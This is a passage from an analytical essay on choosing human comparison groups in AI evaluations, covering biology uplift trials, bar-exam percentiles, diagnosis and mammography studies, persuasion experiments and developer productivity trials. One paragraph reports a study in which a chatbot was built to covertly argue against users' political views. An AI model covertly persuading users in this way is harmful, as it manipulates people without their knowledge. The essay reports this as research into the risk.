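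The phrase "2023-level online resources" is also ambiguous. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so these resources could include a fairly capable chatbot. An evaluator who means the web without LLMs should say so.

Even when controls have no access to AI, their expectations can affect the results. Controls who feel disadvantaged may try less hard, which would exaggerate the uplift. Between the second and eighth weeks, Active Site's controls became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them, while the LLM group became less convinced that the models had helped. But the two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration throughout, so there is little sign that the controls tried less hard. Hong and colleagues also hid each participant's group from the people who assessed the results.

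### How long people have

Active Site's participants had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all. The participants at Los Alamos were given a procedure that takes about three days and could try a second time if they failed. OpenAI's participants had one supervised five-hour session. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, everyone had 16 hours of working time, but some groups could spread it over four days and others over three.

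A time limit affects the comparison only if people reach it. In the OpenAI study, the median participant finished in about three hours, and only two of the 100 ran out of time. Access to GPT-4 did not clearly change how long people took. A longer session might have changed little, unless participants paced themselves to fit the time available.

In the Active Site trial, the LLM group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, on average, than the control group. A shorter trial might have found a larger gap on this task, because fewer controls would have had time to catch up. A short trial is more relevant to an attacker under time pressure, and a long trial to one who could keep trying for months.

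The AI models used in a long trial can change while it is running. In Active Site's 39-day trial, the LLM group got access to GPT-5 on day 28 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Everyone in the group got each new model at the same time, so the comparison with the controls was still fair. But the trial measured the effect of a changing set of models, mostly those available at the start.

Even an eight-week trial may underestimate the eventual effect of AI help. Righetti writes in the METR essay that participants may be slow to learn to use AI well, and that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. But Righetti adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials understate or overstate what happens outside them.

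### What counts as success

Hong and colleagues decided before the trial began that their main measure would be whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 controls (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The researchers lowered the standard for producing the virus after the trial ended. This would normally be a warning sign, but they did not yet know who had been in which group, so they couldn't have chosen a standard that favoured either group.

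The separate tasks give a different picture. These are the success rates that Active Site reported:

| Task | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks, but no difference was statistically significant when the analysis included everyone. For the cell-growing task, the result depended on which participants the analysis included. When it included all 153 and counted those who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures, the p-value was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among the 128 who attended regularly, 80% succeeded with LLMs and 63% without (p = 0.025). The full group is a better basis for causal claims, because only the full groups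 were formed at random. The smaller group is more informative about people who stick with the work, but having a helpful tool might itself have affected attendance.

When Hong and colleagues divided the main tasks into 22 steps, the LLM group was ahead on 21. These leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because only people who pass an early step can pass the later ones. One early advantage can therefore produce a lead at every step that follows.

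Step-by-step scoring can also hide mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues rechecked one planning step in the DNA task, where the original scoring counted 56 people in the LLM group as making the right choice. Many of them had requested both right and wrong materials, and according to their notebooks, only 29 had used a combination and a method that could work. Twelve of the 77 people in the group completed the task, so the success rate at the bench among those who planned correctly was about 21% on the original count and 41% on the revised one. The low overall success rate was therefore due more to the advice people received, and less to their bench work, than the original count implied.

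OpenAI had graders score participants' written answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4. Experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. Completeness scores were 0.82 points higher for experts with the model and 0.41 points higher for students, but OpenAI cautions that models write long answers. A participant using only the web may leave out a detail they know, so the group with GPT-4 could score higher for completeness even if both groups knew the same things.

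At Los Alamos, three of the five people with o1 completed the procedure on the first attempt, compared with one of the five controls. The reported totals after a second attempt were four and three, but Romero-Severson and colleagues also write that only one more control succeeded, which would make the control total two. The risk ratio after both attempts is 1.3 if three controls succeeded and 2 if two did. The pilot showed that such a trial is feasible, but the researchers say it was too small for statistical conclusions.

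Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish. That solves the ceiling problem but makes successes rare, so the trial needs many more people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with the model. To detect a doubling from 25% to 50%, a trial needs about 55 people per group. To detect a doubling from 6.6%, the rate among Active Site's controls, it needs about 320. A small pilot to find out how many people succeed without AI could save a large trial from choosing a task that is too hard or too easy.

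### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the controls and 40.4% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people per group, that would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But the tasks proved much harder than expected, and so few controls succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

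The confidence interval is more informative than the label "not significant". It runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting completion to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. The result does count against a very large effect, because a fivefold uplift would have meant about 25 successes in the LLM group, and there were four.

Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks. They estimated that LLM access multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model) from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%. For the core tasks alone, the estimated multiplier was 1.32.

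The upper end of the interval is 2.62 in both analyses, but 0.79 is the observed ratio for finishing all three core tasks, while 1.42 is a prediction for one typical task. The pooled figure of 1.42 uses more of the data, so it is probably the better guide to whether the models helped at all. However, the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and it assumes that results on one task are informative about another. Both results can fairly be read as showing that the models probably helped modestly and possibly did not help.

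The result still surprised people. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it: 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Internet only | With LLMs | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
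| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists made the worst predictions of the success rates. But dividing one median by the other gives a ratio of 1.3, closer to both the observed ratio and the later pooled estimate than the superforecasters' 2.0. Their main mistake was about the control group, since they expected nearly a third of novices to manage with the internet alone. (The ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what any one virologist believed, and there were only 17 of them.)

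The control group's result was therefore valuable in itself. Righetti notes in the METR essay that people had disagreed sharply about what novices could do without AI, and that the trial gives later studies a baseline.

After seeing the null result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large disease outbreak caused by people in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose, only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters for their estimate if a repeat of the trial with newer models found success rates of 25% with LLMs and 5% without. The median was then 0.7%. A hypothetical fivefold uplift in the laboratory therefore little more than doubled these forecasters' original estimate of the risk.

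### Novices or experts

Some critics think that trials like Active Site's are wrong to study novices. Experts know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. By the time AI can help a novice complete the work, people with partial training may have had useful help for years, and developers who rely on novice trials to detect the risk would learn of it late.

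Two past cases give this objection some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, included trained scientists. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise bad advice or ask a good follow-up question. If so, a null result among novices is weak evidence about experts.

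There is little direct evidence that experts gain more from AI help than novices do. In the OpenAI study, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, but only the experts had the version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse, so the difference could come from the model, the people or chance. Anthropic's trials with PhD-level biologists, described above, found that they wrote better protocols with a model than without, but the trials included no novices for comparison and no laboratory work.

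The best reply to the critics is that novice trials address a different question, which is whether the number of people capable of causing harm is growing. There are far more novices than experts, so a small change among novices could matter as much as a large one among experts. Suppose a country has 100,000 trained biologists and 100 million adults without training, and that the same tiny share of each group wants to cause mass harm. The number of capable attackers that a model adds in each group is

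people in the group × share with intent × added chance of success

If there were a thousand novices for every expert, raising the novices' success rate by 0.01 percentage points would add as many successes as raising the experts' rate by 10 points.

This arithmetic supports studying novices, but it also shows that a trial can't easily measure how often they would succeed at the full task. If 0.01% of assisted novices could succeed, a trial would need about 30,000 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A trial with 77 people can only measure success on easier tasks, and others must then judge what the results imply about the full task. The arithmetic also assumes that the same share of novices and experts intend harm, and an expert's attack might do more damage than a novice's.

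Whom to study depends on the decision the trial will inform. A developer should study novices to learn whether a model lets many more people do dangerous work, and people with relevant training to get early warning or to assess the risk from skilled groups. Anthropic has already moved toward studying trained people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the company already treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds, so its assessment concentrates on experts.

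Trials with experts are harder to run than trials with novices. Righetti writes that expert teams are harder to recruit, that success in novel research is harder to define, and that dual-use research needs more careful oversight. Experts also differ more from one another, since a recent graduate and a professor with 20 years in virology may both qualify. One remedy is to have each expert work both with and without AI, as in the alternating design described earlier, but this requires pairs of equally difficult tasks.

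An expert control group also needs more than a web browser. Experts normally have colleagues, specialised software and their own notes, and a trial that removes these will overstate what AI adds to their work. A growing number of experts now also use AI as a normal tool. Removing it would make their working conditions artificial, and some software developers have declined to join trials that might require them to work without it.

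## Choosing the people a model is compared with

"Human-level" and "superhuman" describe how a model did against particular people working under particular conditions. Anyone who makes such a claim has chosen who those people were, how many took part, what tools, time and pay they had, and whether the model had to beat their average score, the best individual score or a team's score. These choices can determine whether the same model looks superhuman or ordinary.

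Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 110 human baselines in AI evaluations and drew up a checklist for designing, running and reporting them. In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask a developer to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how the developer recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. If there is no human baseline, they ask the developer to explain why and offer another reference point, such as the scores of earlier models.

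### Who else sat the exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the test US law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. Eric Martínez, then a PhD candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked which test takers OpenAI had compared the model with.

A percentile is the share of some group who scored lower. The organisation that writes the Uniform Bar Exam doesn't publish percentiles, so people estimate them from unofficial charts, and a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois puts a score close to GPT-4's 298 at about the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeat takers tend to score lower. Martínez kept the 298 and changed the group:

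| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last step, from everyone to those who passed, follows from simple arithmetic:

percentile among those who passed = (F − f) / (1 − f)

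Here F is the share of all first-timers who scored below GPT-4, and f is the share who failed. Martínez's figures imply that about 30% failed, so the result is (0.62 − 0.30) / 0.70, or about 46%. (Martínez's own summary gives the 48th percentile and the detailed results the 45th. The arithmetic favours the 45th.)

GPT-4's ranking fell furthest on the essays because its score of 140 was just above 135, the equivalent of a pass. On Martínez's assumptions, about 32% of first-timers scored below 135 and another 10% between 135 and 140. Limiting the comparison to people who met the passing standard therefore removes about three-quarters of those GPT-4 beat on the essays.

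These percentiles are estimates, since Martínez had to assume that scores follow a bell curve and that first-timers' scores vary as much as everyone else's. The researchers who first calculated the 90th percentile rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The dispute doesn't affect whether GPT-4 passed, because a pass mark is a fixed score that doesn't depend on how other people did. GPT-4 scored 298, and the usual pass mark is 270.

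The right comparison group depends on the claim. The New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* quotes Martínez's view that first-time test takers are the most accurate comparison, unless the percentile is meant to show how GPT-4 compares with actual lawyers, in which case the group should be people who passed. I think that's right, and the phrase "the top 10% of test takers" is likely to make most readers imagine one of those two groups.

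GPT-4's score was also less fixed than the table suggests. Martínez reran the multiple-choice half with different instructions. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when given worked examples and a prescribed format. Those scores put it at the 48th and 82nd percentiles of people who passed. The essay scores were harder to check because the graders were not trained bar examiners and had not used the official scoring guide. If they had scored the essays nine points too high, GPT-4's essays would have ranked below the 5th percentile of licensed lawyers.

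### Virologists in their own specialities

A percentile among experts also depends on which experts are included. The 2025 paper on the Virology Capabilities Test, the laboratory troubleshooting test described earlier, reported that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions from each expert's own speciality.

Matching questions to experts' specialities makes the baseline stronger. Few virologists work on every kind of virus, so an expert who had to answer questions from across the field, as o3 did, would probably have done worse.

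The short time limit and the ban on consulting colleagues were less favorable to the experts. A virologist would normally ask a colleague about a failed experiment, and might think about it for a day. The 94% figure therefore applies only to experts working alone and fairly quickly.

The size of a model's lead over experts depends partly on how the test is marked. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on the text-only part of a virology test. The test's all-or-nothing marking exaggerates differences. If each question has five statements and a person judges each one independently, someone who is right about 74% of statements will get 22% of questions completely right, which is roughly what the experts scored. Someone who is right about 85% of statements will get 44%. On these assumptions, an 11-percentage-point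 gain in accuracy per statement is enough to double the score. Strict marking may still be the right choice, since one mistake can ruin an experiment, but the doubled score then measures how often answers are flawless and is weaker evidence of a difference in knowledge of virology.

Luck also affects the ranking. An expert with a 22% chance of answering each of 20 questions correctly will typically score about nine percentage points above or below 22% by chance. Some of the 6% of virologists who beat o3 may have been lucky, so the share who are actually better than o3 at the test could be smaller than 6%.

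None of this reaches the laboratory bench, where models of the same period gave Active Site's novices no clear advantage.

### Two comparators in medicine

Microsoft placed tighter limits on its human experts. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. On the 56 most recent cases, 21 doctors from the US and UK averaged 19.9% accuracy. Microsoft's system, running on o3, reached 80% in one configuration and 85.5% in its most accurate one. Microsoft summarised this as four times the doctors' accuracy.

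Nori and colleagues barred the doctors from using search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. They had a good reason, because the cases are on the internet and a search might have turned up the answer. But doctors do look things up in practice, and the 19.9% measures what they could work out from memory. A stronger design would have given them an offline library of textbooks and guidelines that didn't contain the cases.

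All 21 doctors in Microsoft's study were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, but the cases came from across medicine. The virology test, by contrast, asked specialists about their own field. As Nori and colleagues acknowledge, a family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would in practice refer the patient to an oncologist. The researchers also asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged speed. The doctors had no time limit but spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

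Recruiting more doctors would only give a more precise estimate of how generalists perform without their usual resources. The 21 doctors made 764 diagnoses, and a gap of 60 points is far too large to be due to chance.

Microsoft also compared its system with o3 alone. With a simple prompt, o3 diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, after ordering an average of $7,850 worth of tests and visits. Microsoft's system with o3 inside it diagnosed 79.9% correctly for about $2,400. The system is four times as accurate as the doctors, but only about one percentage point more accurate than o3 alone and 70% cheaper. Most of its lead over the doctors came from the underlying model, and in this configuration Microsoft's additions mainly reduced spending on tests and visits.

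Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared AI-supported breast cancer screening with Sweden's existing service, in which two radiologists normally read each mammogram. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the existing service or to screening in which AI determined whether a mammogram needed one reader or two and helped the radiologists spot cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

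This gap is about seven points, compared with Microsoft's 60, but it is much more useful because a health service deciding whether to change its screening can read the answer almost directly from the trial. The trial can't show that AI is better than a radiologist, because radiologists read the mammograms in both groups, and Gommers and colleagues don't claim that it does.

Even with a good comparator, the choice of measure matters. The "cancers" in those percentages are the ones found at screening plus interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the control group had 1.76. Together with the percentages, these rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. That is consistent with earlier results from the same trial. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval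 cancers, cuts workload* reports that those results showed a 29% increase in detection and a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload.

AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. This suggests that most of the extra cancers would not have come to light before the next round. That round might have caught some of them in time, and others might never have made the woman ill, but all of them count as successes in the percentage detected.

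The result was more modest for interval cancers, the trial's main outcome. Their rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so they could conclude that the AI-supported service was not unacceptably worse, but not that it prevented interval cancers. That may be enough, since the service also needs far less of its radiologists' time.

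### The average, the best and the team

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft ask whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or with a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists. The question is especially relevant to their own study, which in effect compared a simulated team with individual human doctors. In their system, one model plays five doctors with different jobs, such as listing possible diagnoses or arguing against the leading one. The most accurate version runs several of these panels and combines their answers.

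A real team might have done far better than 19.9%. If five doctors each had an independent 20% chance of thinking of the right diagnosis, the chance that at least one of them would is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

That figure is optimistic for five generalists, because a case that baffles one will often baffle the others, and the group would also have to recognise the right answer when somebody suggested it. But a team that included the relevant specialist could exceed 67%, so the study doesn't show whether the system would beat a hospital.

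Comparing a model with the best individual sets a different target from comparing it with the average. The top doctor in Microsoft's study was right 41% of the time, about twice the average doctor's score and half the system's. The two comparisons gave opposite impressions in *This House Debates AI*, which describes 100 formal debates between an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, and 20 experienced human debaters. The model won 51.2%, which makes it equal to the humans on average, but it ranked sixth of 21 on mean performance score, behind five of the humans. Each human had only about five debates, though, so a few lucky ones could easily move someone several places.

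Whether a model is "better than the best human" also depends on how many people took the test, so an evaluator can make a model superhuman in this sense by recruiting fewer of them. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 people will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. With a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a model that scores 70 would probably beat everyone in a group of 10 but lose to at least one person in a group of 100.

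### Persuaders from crowd workers to champions

The clearest evidence of how much the choice of people matters comes from persuasion research, in which one team tested similar AI systems against several kinds of people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which members of the public rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was human or AI, and compared each shift in agreement with the shift among people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

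| Human persuaders | What they had | Shift they achieved | AI's lead | AI's shift divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 points | 8.2 points | 2.7 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, three hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, eight hours' paid research, choice of topics | 8.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
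| 43 of those debaters after coaching | Eight more hours with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 | 1.9 |

Every group except the ordinary crowd workers could also win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's effect was about the same in every comparison, at 13 or 14 points, but its lead over the first group was twice its lead over the coached debaters. Depending on whether a writer wanted to alarm or reassure readers, they could report that AI is nearly three times as persuasive as people or 1.4 times as persuasive as well-prepared people. Either claim would be accurate if it named the comparison group.

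Pay and job titles were poor guides to who would be a strong opponent. The canvassers were paid the most per hour and had a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but they did no better than crowd workers who had won a tournament in the task itself. The canvassers had less practice with this kind of text chat, which may explain the result. An evaluator who wants a strong human baseline should probably hold a qualifying round instead of relying on CVs.

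Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the averages hid a few people who could match the AI. They made 318 estimates of individual persuasiveness, counting the coached debaters twice, and none exceeded the AI's average. The highest was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. These estimates were adjusted towards each person's group average, because a few lucky conversations can inflate an individual's score. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance. The AI was therefore more persuasive than the average person in the study, and apparently more persuasive than every individual.

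But the AI beat the debaters by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

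I think both versions of the comparison are fair. A campaign that uses AI won't slow it down, so the unrestricted version is the better guide to what AI could do to politics. The restricted version matters for claims about skill. It suggests that the AI argues about as well as a champion debater and does it much faster, which is less unsettling than an AI that has found a new way to persuade people.

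The study's rules may have widened the gap between the AI and the human persuaders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. Canvassers working by text could normally paste in prepared paragraphs. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have slowed the humans down. Nobody has tested debaters who can use prepared arguments.

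In a further experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence, and talking to a canvasser by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, which is the ratio of these two increases. If people gave 30 pence after the neutral chat, they would give about 51 pence after talking to the AI and 37 after talking to a canvasser, so the AI would bring in 1.4 times as much money. The ratio of increases is also imprecise, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is a much more precise estimate, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

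All of these experiments put people into a conversation designed to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared that situation with something closer to everyday use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

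The people and the topic were the same, so the difference comes from how the persuasion reached them. Hidden arguments aren't necessarily one-twentieth as convincing as open ones, because people may seldom raise economic policy with a chatbot, and the 1-point figure includes everyone who hardly ever did. The gap is also smaller on the underlying attitude scale, where it is about tenfold (0.034 standard deviations against 0.36). Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. That seems right for ordinary chatbot use, but it is less reassuring about campaigns that start conversations themselves, for instance by text message.

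*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. Like the mammography trial, this study used current practice as the comparator, but its participants had agreed to pay attention, whereas a campaign advertisement has to get the attention of people who haven't. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's victories over human experts have so far produced no visible effect outside such studies. These effects would be hard to see, so their absence is weak evidence against reading "beats world champions" as "can swing an election".

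### When a weak baseline is the right one

If the realistic alternative to an AI is a person with no training and nobody to ask, that person is the correct comparator, and comparing the AI with a panel of champions would give the wrong answer. *This House Debates AI* criticises earlier research on persuasion for relying on weak human baselines, and much of this section makes similar criticisms, but those criticisms don't apply in this case.

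In the donation example, the relevant figure for a charity that already pays canvassers to chat with donors is the 14.7 pence by which the AI beat them. A charity that can't afford canvassers would otherwise have no conversations with donors, so the 21.3 pence is closer to what it would gain. The comparison with no conversation also suits a fraudster who has no staff. Hackenburg and colleagues write that the effect of AI persuasion on society depends on what it displaces, and that nobody yet knows how often it displaces other persuasion and how often nothing.

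The reply justifies using a weak baseline to measure a model's added effect. It doesn't justify calling the model "superhuman" or "expert-level", which requires a comparison with highly skilled people working in good conditions. Evaluators mislead readers when they measure only added effect and then report one of these labels.

An evaluator who compares a model with unaided people has to show that those people would have no help without the model, since most people who can't call an expert can now use a free chatbot.

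Nori and colleagues suggest that their results point to gains for clinicians in remote and under-resourced settings. A lone generalist is the right comparison there, since no specialist is available. But a doctor in a remote clinic may well have a phone and a textbook, which the doctors in the study were not allowed to use. The clinic's patients will mostly have common illnesses, while every case in the test was hard and none of the patients was healthy. Microsoft's system also scored 80% using about $2,400 worth of tests and visits per patient, which such a clinic may be unable to provide. The system has another mode that only asks questions, without ordering tests. Comparing that mode, on the clinic's patients, with a generalist who has the clinic's books and equipment would come much closer to the choice the clinic faces.

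## Comparing AI with people's working time and paid work

For someone who already knows how to do a job, the realistic alternative to using AI is doing the job without it, and the natural measure is time. In 2025, METR could still run that comparison directly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's randomised trial with 16 developers of open-source software. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, from a project they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

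Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had. The table applies each figure to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI | A 60-minute task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
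| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' recollection after the trial | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured times | +19% | 71 minutes |

Only the measured figure compares AI with work that people did without it. Nobody did the same task twice, so a developer who recalls saving 20% is comparing a job they remember with one they have to imagine. The gap of 43 percentage points between the forecast and the measurement shows how far off the developers' expectations were. If they had forecast no change, the gap would have been 19 points, but AI would have slowed them down just as much.

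The forecasts did help correct for differences in task difficulty. In a simple comparison of averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI. But before the coin flips, the developers had also estimated how long each task would take without AI, and by those estimates the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder. Adjusting for this reduced the figure to 19%.

The developers' own unaided work was also a demanding comparator. They worked on projects averaging over a million lines of code, and AI slowed them down more on the issues they knew best. Becker and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which AI made programmers 56% faster at writing a very basic web server. They caution that their result doesn't rule out large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

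### How the no-AI control broke down

METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now shortened the returning developers' tasks by 18%, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% shorter, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept that condition.

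A developer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. If AI shortens eight of them by 5% and the other two by 75%, it cuts the total from 20 hours to 16.2, a saving of 19%. But if the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial because they might be randomly assigned to be done by hand, the trial will find a saving of only 5%. When METR asked, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held some tasks back. One said they avoided issues that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI.

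People who decline to take part have a similar effect. If seven developers in ten save 5% and the other three save 40%, the average saving is 15.5%. If those three decline, the measured average is 5%.

Among the tasks that developers did submit, the coin flip still makes a fair comparison. But that comparison now estimates the effect of AI only for developers who are willing to work by hand, and only on the tasks they are willing to do that way. Unfinished tasks are a more serious problem because they arise after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to complete a task once they learned that they couldn't use AI for it, and one completed none of those tasks. If developers abandon the longest tasks, the ones they finish make working by hand look quicker than it is.

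METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound. That is likely, but developers withheld tasks because they *expected* AI to save a lot of time on them, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be very wrong. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour high gains, estimated a speedup of 20%, compared with 6% for METR's data overall. It included only tasks that developers had submitted, so the gains on withheld tasks may be larger still.

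The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not wanting to risk "no AI" on important or daunting tasks.

### What can replace it

One way to keep a control group is to give it an older model. In a pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. This design prevented participants from withholding tasks and let them all use AI. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group had achieved after eight, which METR reports as a 1.8-fold speedup.

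The speedup is measured against Opus 4.6, so it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. It also depends on how quickly progress slows during the task. Suppose people using the older model cut the script's running time by 38% after 4.4 hours and by 40% after eight. If people using a newer model reach 40% in 4.4 hours, they are 1.8 times as fast, but only two percentage points ahead at that moment.

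Surveys also compare work with AI to work without it, but respondents have to imagine the work without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

The speed gain from AI is measured against doing the same tasks by hand, and the value gain against what the person would have done without AI. Someone who uses AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of eight has worked eight times as fast. But without AI, they might have skipped the dashboard and spent the hour on something more important.

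Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial, which found a slowdown, was under way. The two results could both be right, since the people, tasks and measures differed, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution. METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Records of AI use have the opposite selection problem to the trial, which was missing tasks that people especially wanted to give to AI. The records contain only tasks that people did give to it. METR (2026) analysed seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, and estimated that the AI-assisted tasks would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. METR describes this result as a soft upper bound on the true gain.

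Surveys can also ask what people would give up to keep AI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median was 40% of the team's staff. These answers may be the most useful for setting a budget, but they are opinions about a situation the researchers haven't faced.

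### Whose hours a time horizon counts

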